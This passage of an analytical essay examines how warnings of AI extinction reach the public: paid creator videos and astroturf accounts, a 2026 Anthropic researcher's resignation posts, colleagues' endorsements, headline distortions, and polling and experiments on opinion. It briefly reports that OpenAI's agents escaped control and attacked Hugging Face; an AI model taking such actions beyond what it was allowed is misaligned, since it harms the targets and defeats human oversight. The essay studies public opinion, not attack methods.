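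Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, set out how a funder might compare such videos. (Austin Chen also co-founded Frame.) They proposed this measure:

$$\text{quality-adjusted minutes} = \text{views} \times \text{length} \times \text{share watched} \times Q_a \times Q_f \times Q_m$$

$Q_a$ is higher for a more influential audience, and $Q_f$ is higher if the video conveys its message well. $Q_m$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message agrees with the funder's values, so a clear and accurate video that argues for faster AI development would have a negative score. Chen and Abramovitch published the calculation with their data, which allowed creators to point out errors. They estimated that a good channel produced between 150 and 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, but the formula does not measure whether viewers learned anything or changed their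 minds.

Whether persuasion is covert depends on whether viewers can tell who paid and whether the creator is free to disagree. Hank Green did a paid post for ControlAI but told the *Post* that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", so the payment does not appear to have bought his opinion. He said he took other views seriously, and he had also interviewed critics of AI hype without a sponsor.

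A blogger at fromjason.xyz complained that Green had promoted Yudkowsky's book in an hour-long video without telling viewers that many people regard such warnings as a strategy for capturing regulators. The blogger also wrote that Yudkowsky expected the singularity in 2025, although Yudkowsky had refused to give any date when he appeared on Bankless.

The physicist and YouTube creator Sabine Hossenfelder described a much worse arrangement in a video of 5 September 2026. By Huxiu's account, a lobbying group offered her a large fee to warn that AI would destroy humanity, but would not reveal who was funding it. The group had already written the script, chosen the papers she should cite and specified how frightened she should look. She refused. No funder has been named, so her story is not evidence against Frame, FLI or ControlAI in particular. If it is accurate, though, somebody was willing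 to pay for the kind of hidden endorsement that Sacks complained about.

Hossenfelder said people were also paying for optimism about AI. Build American AI, a group that opposes strict regulation, offered creators $5,000 a post, according to Huxiu. WIRED (2026) found two influencers who labelled their posts for the group as advertisements but didn't name it. One of them told her 412,000 Instagram followers that investing in American AI was important for innovation and jobs. Her followers could tell that someone had paid her, but not that the payer was trying to influence a political debate.

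The most deceptive case involved two accounts on X that appeared to be on opposite sides. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and the watchdog researcher Tyler Johnston connected both to Build American AI, according to the newsletter Obsolete. One was called "Doomers are dumb", and the other, "John Doomer", posed as someone who feared AI and posted violent rhetoric. People who saw the second account would have got their idea of the warning from an account linked to its opponents.

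## Why did one resignation in September 2026 reach so many more people?

Seven posts that Jacob Coxon put on X on the evening of 8 September 2026 drew far more views than any of the videos that campaigners paid for. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, was resigning from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, for four months at Anthropic and before that at OpenAI.

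Unlike Hinton, Coxon had no reputation that would add weight to the warning. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), he became interested in the danger at school in Oxford, where he read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A former colleague described him as a "normal researcher". The newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge* noted that he had never before posted on X or spoken publicly about his fears, though he had signed the July letter.

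### The first two days

Coxon had already talked to Amrith Ramkumar of the *Wall Street Journal* that Tuesday. The Greek newspaper To Vima republished the resulting story, in which he said that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". He also thought it "kind of insane" that engineers were doing this work on laptops in San Francisco rather than in a desert bunker like the Manhattan Project scientists.

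*I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), cites sceptics who say the *Journal* published its story 18 minutes before Coxon's first post. That post's identification number, which encodes the time, puts it at about 8:04 p.m. New York time. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who chose sensible words for the press admitted their fear in private.

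Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same night in a post reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026) made clear in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account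 "broadly accurate".

Coxon gave more interviews over the next two days. He told *WIRED* that colleagues were calling the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". In *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Gonzales (2026) stresses that Coxon was not talking about today's systems. Coxon also appeared on CNN's *Anderson Cooper 360*. The entertainment site Comic Sands used a still from that interview to illustrate *Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns Before Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), whose full headline describes his posts as an "Alarming Rant".

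The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take the former Anthropic researcher seriously. The story also reached reporters who don't write about technology. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, mentions Crow and describes a group chat of such reporters, where a friend who covers the arts for a local news outlet asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

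On 10 September Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He already usually put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, so he was repeating his own view rather than adding new support for Hubinger's. Paul Christiano's statement the day before showed a bigger change of view. He had long expected AI to develop gradually enough for people to make it safe, but now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

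### What politicians did

Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg, who collected these reactions, found no earlier industry warning that drew such an immediate response from both American parties.

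Some of that response was already under way. The *Journal*'s first story on Coxon reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence the week before. Their bill, presented on 23 September, would also create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

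The same doubt applies to the Senate briefing that Sanders held on 16 September. Curi (2026) broke the news in *Scoop* at about 2 p.m. on 9 September, 18 hours after Coxon's first post. Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that the speakers would be Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. A senator's office could arrange this in 18 hours, but it seems likelier that Sanders was already planning the briefing and that Coxon made it bigger news. Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* (2026) introduced Hinton as the man who quit Google so that he could warn people, which is a simplified account of his departure.

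The week before, by contrast, the Trump administration had won unanimous support from the G20 countries for guidelines that favour light regulation, according to The Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). When Trump was asked about AI safety, he talked about beating China.

### How good are the numbers?

The usual comparison comes from Lichtenberg's article in *Fortune*. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views on X, Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours, and Coxon's passed 100 million. *Fortune* disclosed that its journalists used generative AI to research the story and that an editor checked it, so the figures need a second source.

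Several sources give a figure for Coxon's resignation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave over 115 million on 9 September, Forlini gave over 150 million on the afternoon of the 10th, and paddo counted 169 million by the 13th. The figures for Leike and Sharma are less well supported. The blogger gives 6 million for Leike and about 1 million for Sharma, but also links to Lichtenberg's article and may have copied them from there. Even if Leike's true figure were twice as high, Coxon's would still be more than ten times larger.

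Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight", but view counts on X do not measure how many people saw a post. X counts how often a post appears on a screen, so someone who scrolls past it three times can add three views without reading it.

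Reposts are a better sign of interest than views, and the gap in reposts is smaller. Coxon's post got about 169 times as many views as Sharma's but only about 33 times as many reposts (164,000 compared with about 5,000). That is one repost for roughly every 1,000 views of Coxon's post, and one for every 200 views of Sharma's. The comparison is rough because the counts cover different lengths of time, but it suggests that Coxon's post reached many people who had no particular wish to pass it on, as one would expect once X's ranking software and the news were showing it so widely.

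Coxon's post collected about 150 million views in its first 44 hours and only about 19 million more in the following two and a half days, so whatever caused its reach had mostly happened by 10 September. Amodei's essay of 12 September came too late to explain that reach, as did his remark to CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Coxon was also already famous by the time the *Journal* published its profile calling him "the Face of AI Safety", which Hindustan Times carried as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026).

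### Why this one?

| | Leike | Sharma | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Views on X | 6.1 million | About 1 million | Over 150 million in two days |
| Complaint | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | "The world is in peril" | AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" |
| Public support from serving colleagues | None, by paddo's account | None, by paddo's account | Yes, the same night |
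| Recent escape of AI agents | No | No | Yes |
| Opposition to data centres | Barely an issue | Becoming a majority | Majority |

Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but Leike was complaining about priorities inside one company. Sharma, who planned to study poetry, wrote a vaguer two-page letter, with footnotes, about "interconnected crises" beyond AI. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from AI companies that week. Steven Adler's wording was the closest to Coxon's. When he announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, he called the race to build AGI a "very risky gamble", as Fortune (2025) reported. Only Coxon told readers that they might die, and roughly when, and this plain wording may help explain why his resignation reached more people.

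#### Colleagues who agreed

Hubinger's reply explains nearly all of the resignation's reach, according to paddo, who argues that one person's resignation is a claim but becomes a disclosure when the head of alignment science endorses it and attaches a number. Ramkumar made a similar point on the PBS News Hour, in *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). He had thought others at Anthropic might distance themselves from Coxon, but they did the opposite. Axios wrote that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive".

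The main change after the resignation was that the public noticed the warning. AI staff had not been very silent before then, and hundreds of prominent people had signed a sentence about extinction in 2023. This history weakens the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's description of the result as a preference cascade, in which people who have kept a view to themselves discover that others share it and start to speak. Kuran and Sunstein's account of knowledge falsification describes the silence that comes before such a cascade. paddo's blog also lists Jakub Pachocki's call for "extreme caution" among the replies to Coxon, but Pachocki had published it two days before Coxon resigned.

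Support from colleagues is good evidence that Coxon described their beliefs correctly, but much weaker evidence that those beliefs are true. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks that many people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, have lost touch with how outsiders see AI, and that working there distorts their forecasts.

#### The shares

Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Forlini wrote that Coxon "gave up his shares", which is slightly too strong, because he never owned them. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion, so waiting until November could have been very profitable. Leaving before then is real evidence that he was sincere, and better evidence than Hinton's departure, though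 nobody has published what the shares would have been worth. Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, but if anything they make him more credible, since a ban on improving AI models would presumably reduce their value.

The shares came too late to explain the post's reach. The post already had more than 115 million views when Axios published the interview.

#### An example people could picture

Forlini and her editor thought that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had made readers more anxious. Ramkumar also mentioned hacking by AI. This fits the availability heuristic well, since by September people who heard that AI might escape human control could remember a case. Leike and Sharma had no similar case to cite.

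But the attack became public in July, and the employees' letter a week later had more than a thousand signatures, some from people far more senior than Coxon. The letter made news but drew a much smaller reaction than the resignation did in September. A vivid example may have been necessary for that reaction, but it was not enough to cause it.

#### Anger about data centres and jobs

Lichtenberg favours the explanation that Americans had turned against the industry for other reasons. Three separate trackers showed opposition to data centres reaching a majority in February and March 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey shortly before Coxon's post, 64 per cent said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about their electricity bills. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, had moved to pause or restrict data centres over the summer.

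People who already distrust a company will more readily believe the worst of it. Lambert argues that researchers had been giving warnings for years, but the public only became receptive in 2026. Neither writer shows that the people angry about electricity bills were the ones who shared Coxon's post. The earlier cases don't fully fit this explanation either. Leike got about six times as many views as Sharma, although the public hardly cared about data centres when Leike resigned in 2024. Leike was better known, which probably mattered more.

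#### Luck

Coxon had no followers when he published his first post, so it could only spread if other people shared it. Three accounts that write about AI policy quoted it within 15 minutes, according to paddo. Lichtenberg points to research on information cascades, in which people copy what they see others do. A post that gets enough attention early, perhaps because of its timing or because the right account shared it, can spread widely while another with the same content does not. Lambert believes nobody involved, including Coxon, knew the post would spread so far.

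#### Too many differences and too few cases

We can't tell which of these causes mattered most by comparing Coxon with Leike and Sharma, because nearly all the causes were present in September and absent before. To learn how much the colleagues mattered, we would need a resignation with the same escape in the news, the same public anger and the same blunt wording, but silence from colleagues, and we don't have one. The causes probably also strengthened one another. "AI could kill all humans" sounds more believable from Anthropic's head of alignment science a few weeks after AI agents have hacked a company, and less like a joke to someone already annoyed about AI.

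Luck is even harder to separate from the other causes, because nobody can publish the same post again to the same public and see whether it fails. Everyone who explained the post's success also did so afterward.

My best guess is that the colleagues' support mattered most, because it came early and the other two resignations lacked it. But Hubinger and Marks may have replied partly because the post was already spreading. Knowing how many views it had when Hubinger replied would help, but the published totals start the next day.

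### How two deadlines became one date

Coxon's deadline, "by the end of the decade", was about four years away at most, while Hubinger's, "within the next decade", ran until September 2036. Coxon was describing what other people believed and gave no probability, but Hubinger gave one and called it personal.

Fourteen hours after the first post, Leong (2026) published *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*. Coxon was the one who quit, but the 2036 date came from Hubinger, and the headline omitted the 10 per cent probability attached to it. The headline also called Coxon a safety researcher, although his job was to make models more capable. Forlini's headline used the other date, 2030, and presented it as Coxon's own claim. Kanchwala, in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, quoted Coxon exactly but did not say whose belief he was describing.

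Television coverage changed who the estimate was attributed to. On the PBS News Hour, the presenter Geoff Bennett attributed the "roughly 10 percent chance" to Coxon. Ramkumar quoted Hubinger as saying "We think" where he had written "I personally think", which made his personal estimate sound like a company's. Ramkumar did tell viewers that the researchers were not necessarily calling the probability high, a qualification that few headlines had room for.

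Most journalists kept the word "could", and some made the message milder. Huamani wrote that "some" people working on AI believed it could "threaten human life" by the end of the decade, a phrase that could describe a bad accident rather than extinction. CTV News put "playing with our lives" in quotation marks, then correctly quoted the original word, "gambling".

Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with the 10 per cent from the 2022 survey of AI researchers. The percentages match, but Hubinger's claim was much stronger because it was about everybody dying within ten years. The survey question about losing control set no deadline and also counted permanent disempowerment.

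The most alarming headline came from a critic, the computer scientist Cal Newport, who doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent. His title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, described a warning as a threat. Readers who saw only the title would have come away more frightened of extinction than Newport is. He thinks the danger comes from a narrow kind of system, which companies equip with hacking tools and leave running for days without supervision, and he wants them to stop building it.

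### "Receipts, proof, timelines, screenshots"

Forlini borrowed that demand from a reality television star. She complained that Coxon had not named any project that somebody could shut down, or published any emails showing that managers ignored a warning. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expected bad policy to follow. Ian Krietzberg of *Puck* pointed out that Coxon was not really a whistleblower, because he had revealed nothing about either company that was not already public.

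Krietzberg is right, and Coxon more or less agreed. He told Axios, whose headline had called him a whistleblower, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He was worried about the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." In the *Journal* he described Anthropic's safety work as earnest and said no company could do this responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

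That argument is about competition, so he didn't need a leaked email to make it. The relevant evidence, such as the escaped agents and Pachocki's admission that no lab has solved alignment, was already public. But his opening accusation, that neither company was acting responsibly, sounds like a claim about conduct. Readers could easily have expected an example, and he had none to offer from Anthropic.

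Forlini's complaint that he suggested no remedy is less fair, because he wrote in his sixth post that a solution "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". She also saw some value in his vagueness, since other employees might find it easier to speak up if nobody expected them to provide documents.

None of this is evidence for or against the extinction claim. Axios thought Congress should hear the warnings but also called them "impossible to validate or appraise".

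### Did anyone help him?

Coxon planned the announcement. He gave a newspaper an exclusive interview before he posted, and the story was ready to run that evening. Ramkumar confirmed on television that the two had spoken that day. Lambert calls this "opportunistic media coordination" and distinguishes it from a mass political campaign. He suspects that Coxon also told advocacy groups in advance and asked them to share the post, but offers no proof. Joe Rogan's interview with the campaigner Daniel Kokotajlo came out the same day, which made the announcement look more organised than it may have been.

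On 24 September, the publication Pirate Wires made a more specific allegation. It reported that DEY., a public relations firm with many clients in AI safety, had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he was not working with any third party. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the report to a web forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. The next morning, Smith (2026) called the report proof in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, published on the conservative site RedState.

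"Receipts" overstates the evidence, because Pirate Wires relied on unnamed sources. If Coxon hired a firm after his post had reached 100 million views, he might well have wanted help with the calls, and the hiring would show only that his denial was false. The more important claim is that DEY. booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews timed to overlap with Coxon's announcement. If that is true, other people knew the date and prepared to use it, but the claim rests on a single anonymous source.

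Coxon meets the three tests for an availability entrepreneur whether or not the firm helped him. He arranged publicity for the warning before he gave it. He worded it for the public, including the assurance "This is not a marketing stunt", which his colleagues at Anthropic did not need. He also urged other researchers to "call for different conditions". The evidence about his wording is the weakest of the three because it comes only from the finished posts. He does not seem to have planned for the warning to spread so widely.

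Hubinger fits the description of an amplification station better. He received Coxon's message, confirmed it and added the number that reporters then repeated. Axios found that people saw his reply, which came a few weeks before Anthropic sold shares, as either a terrible gaffe or deliberate fear marketing. There is no evidence that he had prepared the reply, and in it he told the public, including prospective shareholders, that the company had no plan for controlling what it was trying to build.

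## What did the coverage do to public opinion?

Three weeks after Coxon resigned, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. That figure is not enough to judge the effect of the warnings, because coverage can affect people in at least three ways. They may hear the extinction claim, come to think extinction likely, or come to rank it above their other worries, and any of these can happen without the next.

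The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered American voters around the start of June 2026, and 27 per cent said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that a quarter of all voters held the belief without naming AI as a top issue. "Don't care" is too strong, because someone who named prices and health care might still care a good deal about AI.

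It is harder to find out how many people have heard the claim. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked at Google searches for "AI extinction". These peaked at a low level in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence warning. The British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November made little difference to searches. But searches are a poor measure of awareness, because people who read about extinction on a front page have no need to look it up.

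### What five headlines can do

The best evidence that the message itself changes minds comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists from the University of Zurich, were testing the complaint that talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had made much the same complaint about the pause letter.

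Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through the research website Prolific. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May one had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June one had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five about AI's immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

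Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed two things, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be. In June they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

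The table gives the average difference between people who read the extinction headlines and people who read nothing.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (significant) | Not asked | +0.25 (significant) |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (significant) | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1 to 10 | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
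| Impact of immediate risks | 1 to 10 | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

"Significant" here means that the result was still statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, some will look right by chance. An effect of 0.28 is small, equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one step on the scale while the rest stay where they are. In June, a rise of 0.31 on a ten-point version of the same question was not significant after the correction.

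Only one result in the table supports the complaint about distraction. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, but this narrowly missed significance (corrected p = 0.051). There was no such drop in the larger June experiment. In every group that month, people also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Yet they rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, so some of them may not have been picturing the death of everyone.

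So a few headlines can slightly raise people's estimate of how much harm AI could do to humanity, at least while they fill in a questionnaire. Years of coverage might have a much larger effect if it accumulates, or a much smaller one if people stop noticing. The participants also read alone, whereas in Kuran and Sunstein's cascades people persuade one another. The control group had already lived through the coverage of 2023, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines, not the effect of coverage compared with none.

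The result also applies only to individuals. Newspapers have limited staff and parliaments have limited time, so extinction could still crowd out other harms in both, even if readers remained as concerned about those harms as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes this reservation about funding, regulation and agenda-setting.

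Opinion shifted more after a longer exposure, a talk and two-sided discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book at Harvard in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development went ahead unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and a fifth lowered it. This fits Kuran and Sunstein's condition that cascades need people with little information of their own. But people who attend such a talk are unusual, since their median estimate was already 50 per cent beforehand, and the study had no comparison group.

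### What repeated polls found

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 1,989 that November (YouGov, 2023). The late 2024 figure below comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and the 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025). The other column is from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

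| Date | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | | 37% |
| December 2022 | | 38% |
| April 2023 | 46% | |
| Summer 2023 | | 52% |
| November 2023 | 43% | |
| August 2024 | | 51% |
| Late 2024 | 36% | |
| March 2025 | 37% | |
| June 2025 | 43% | 50% |
| June 2026 | | 52% |

YouGov's polls show no sign that the extinction statement of May 2023 made the public more worried about extinction. Concern was slightly lower that November than in April, and had fallen another seven points a year later. The April figure is an imperfect baseline, however, because newspapers had begun covering the pause letter five days earlier. The rise in 2025 may be partly chance, since a sample of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of around four points.

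Pew's measure of concern about AI jumped 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. The pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement all came in that period, but it was also when millions of people first tried ChatGPT. The figure has barely moved since, through three years of further warnings. Pew also asked about AI in daily life, so a person worried only about losing a job would count as concerned.

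By September 2026 the average hid a political split. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern had risen from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent among liberals, but had gone from 45 to 44 per cent among conservatives. Both groups had seen the same progress in AI and could have read the same warnings, so something else must have affected how they responded, perhaps whom they trusted or what their own politicians told them.

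Being concerned about extinction is also different from expecting it. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 44 per cent of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70 per cent for nuclear weapons and a quarter for an alien invasion. Presumably few of that quarter were worried about aliens, so it would be unwise to read such answers as firm forecasts.

#### After Coxon's resignation

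In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned, 35 per cent somewhat, 14 per cent not so concerned and 11 per cent not at all. The wording makes it easy to express concern, because a person can be somewhat concerned that something "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely. Asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own.

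Quinnipiac's 73 per cent comes without an earlier result for the survival question, so it cannot show a rise. It is also not directly comparable with YouGov's March 2026 poll, in which 41 per cent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. YouGov did not name AI in that question, and it asked about the actual end of humanity instead of a potential threat. It also used an online panel that anyone can join, while Quinnipiac telephoned random numbers. Some of the 32-point gap may be a real change, but nobody can tell how much.

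Quinnipiac asked a broader question both before and after Coxon's posts. In March, 55 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53 per cent did. The posts did not make people more negative about AI in general.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026), published on Our World in Data, compares five survey results, including the March figure. It uses only surveys that chose people at random. The choice of answers strongly affected the positive share. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37 per cent chose in its latest survey, and only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, and 34 per cent expected more good than harm. But negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. This is good evidence that Americans dislike AI, but weak evidence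 about their views on extinction, which none of the five questions mentions. Four of the surveys also took place before Coxon resigned.

Outlets altered the polls' findings when reporting them, much as they had with the survey of AI researchers. On 16 September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk. The headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described people who saw a risk as fearing it.

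Americans are not typical, either. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

### Why extinction comes last in another survey

Trippenbach and colleagues got a result that looks like the opposite of Quinnipiac's. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, which each showed four of the messages and asked which would do most, and which least, to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk had the lowest average score. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18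 to 24.

The method is called maximum difference scaling. In its simplest form, each message gets a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen as most} - \text{times chosen as least}}{\text{times shown}}$$

A father might rate his worry about AI's effect on his children at nine out of ten, its effect on his job at eight, and extinction at seven. If a pollster asks only about extinction, he says he is concerned and joins the 73 per cent. If a survey makes him choose among messages on these subjects, he may pick extinction as the weakest every time, giving it the lowest possible score, −1, even though his opinion has not changed.

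When people rate each concern separately, they can say they are concerned about everything. In YouGov's poll of March 2026, 84 per cent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83 per cent about its effect on privacy. Forced choices show the order of people's concerns but not how strong they are, and something has to come last even if everybody is terrified of it. Trippenbach and colleagues also ranked messages rather than worries, and someone might think extinction the worst danger of all but still doubt that a petition would help.

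### The case against talking about extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues argue from this test and older psychology research that warnings of extinction get attention but do not move people to act. They give three reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death and defend themselves by dismissing the message. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

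To remedy this, they propose talking about jobs and children. They recommend deliberately using the availability heuristic, citing the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. They write that such stories are useful "regardless of how common they may be". In Kuran and Sunstein's terms, this is an unusually open plan for an availability campaign. They hope public anger over such cases will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability laws, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, but they admit it might lead only to age limits for chatbots.

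Two of the four co-authors wrote for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public to act on AI. The others worked at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They have a strategy to defend, and the results support it. But they also say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no wish to belittle the extinction claim.

The test was fairly limited. With only three messages per theme, one bad sentence can pull down a theme's average, and the researchers found that a single line about an AI therapist had done this to mental health. They also acknowledge that no experiment has yet confirmed their psychological explanations in the case of AI. Participants only predicted what they would do and did not actually sign anything.

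The paper came out in November 2025, ten months before Coxon said on X that AI could kill everyone and politicians in both American parties responded within days. Their response is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply dismiss such messages. It fits better with the paper's own account of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did change opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues explain this exception by noting that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. By September 2026 the public also had an example of AI escaping control, though it was far milder.

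Still, views and statements by senators do not amount to a movement. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, but people can support a rule without basing their vote on it. Repeating the message test and *The Argument*'s question about top issues would show whether extinction has risen in people's priorities since the resignation.

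### Campaign or progress?

The hardest problem in measuring the coverage's effect on public opinion is that warnings and progress in AI tend to arrive together. ChatGPT gave people a reason to worry and campaigners an audience in the same few months. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises a similar difficulty for critics who blame the boom in AI investment on talk of extinction, since the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both.

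To separate the two, researchers need people who saw the same progress but not the same campaign. A group that buys advertisements could choose half of a set of towns at random, advertise only there, and ask the same questions everywhere before and after:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{change where it advertised}) - (\text{change elsewhere})$$

Suppose the share of people who think extinction likely rises from 30 to 38 per cent in the towns with advertisements and from 30 to 35 per cent in the others. The campaign then accounts for three points of the eight-point rise, and everything else, including AI itself, accounts for the other five. Researchers should ask people separately whether they have heard the claim, how likely they think it is and where they rank it, then repeat the questions months later. They could test sponsored videos in a similar trial by paying a random half of the participants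 to watch them, which would be far more informative than a view count.

Researchers can't run such a trial on a post that spreads worldwide overnight. The next best thing would be a weekly poll with unchanged wording. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and Coxon resigned in September, so a jump in only one of those months would strongly suggest which event mattered. Even then, a September jump would not be due to Coxon alone, because the July attack had made his warning easier to believe.

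## Does an organised campaign make the warning less credible?

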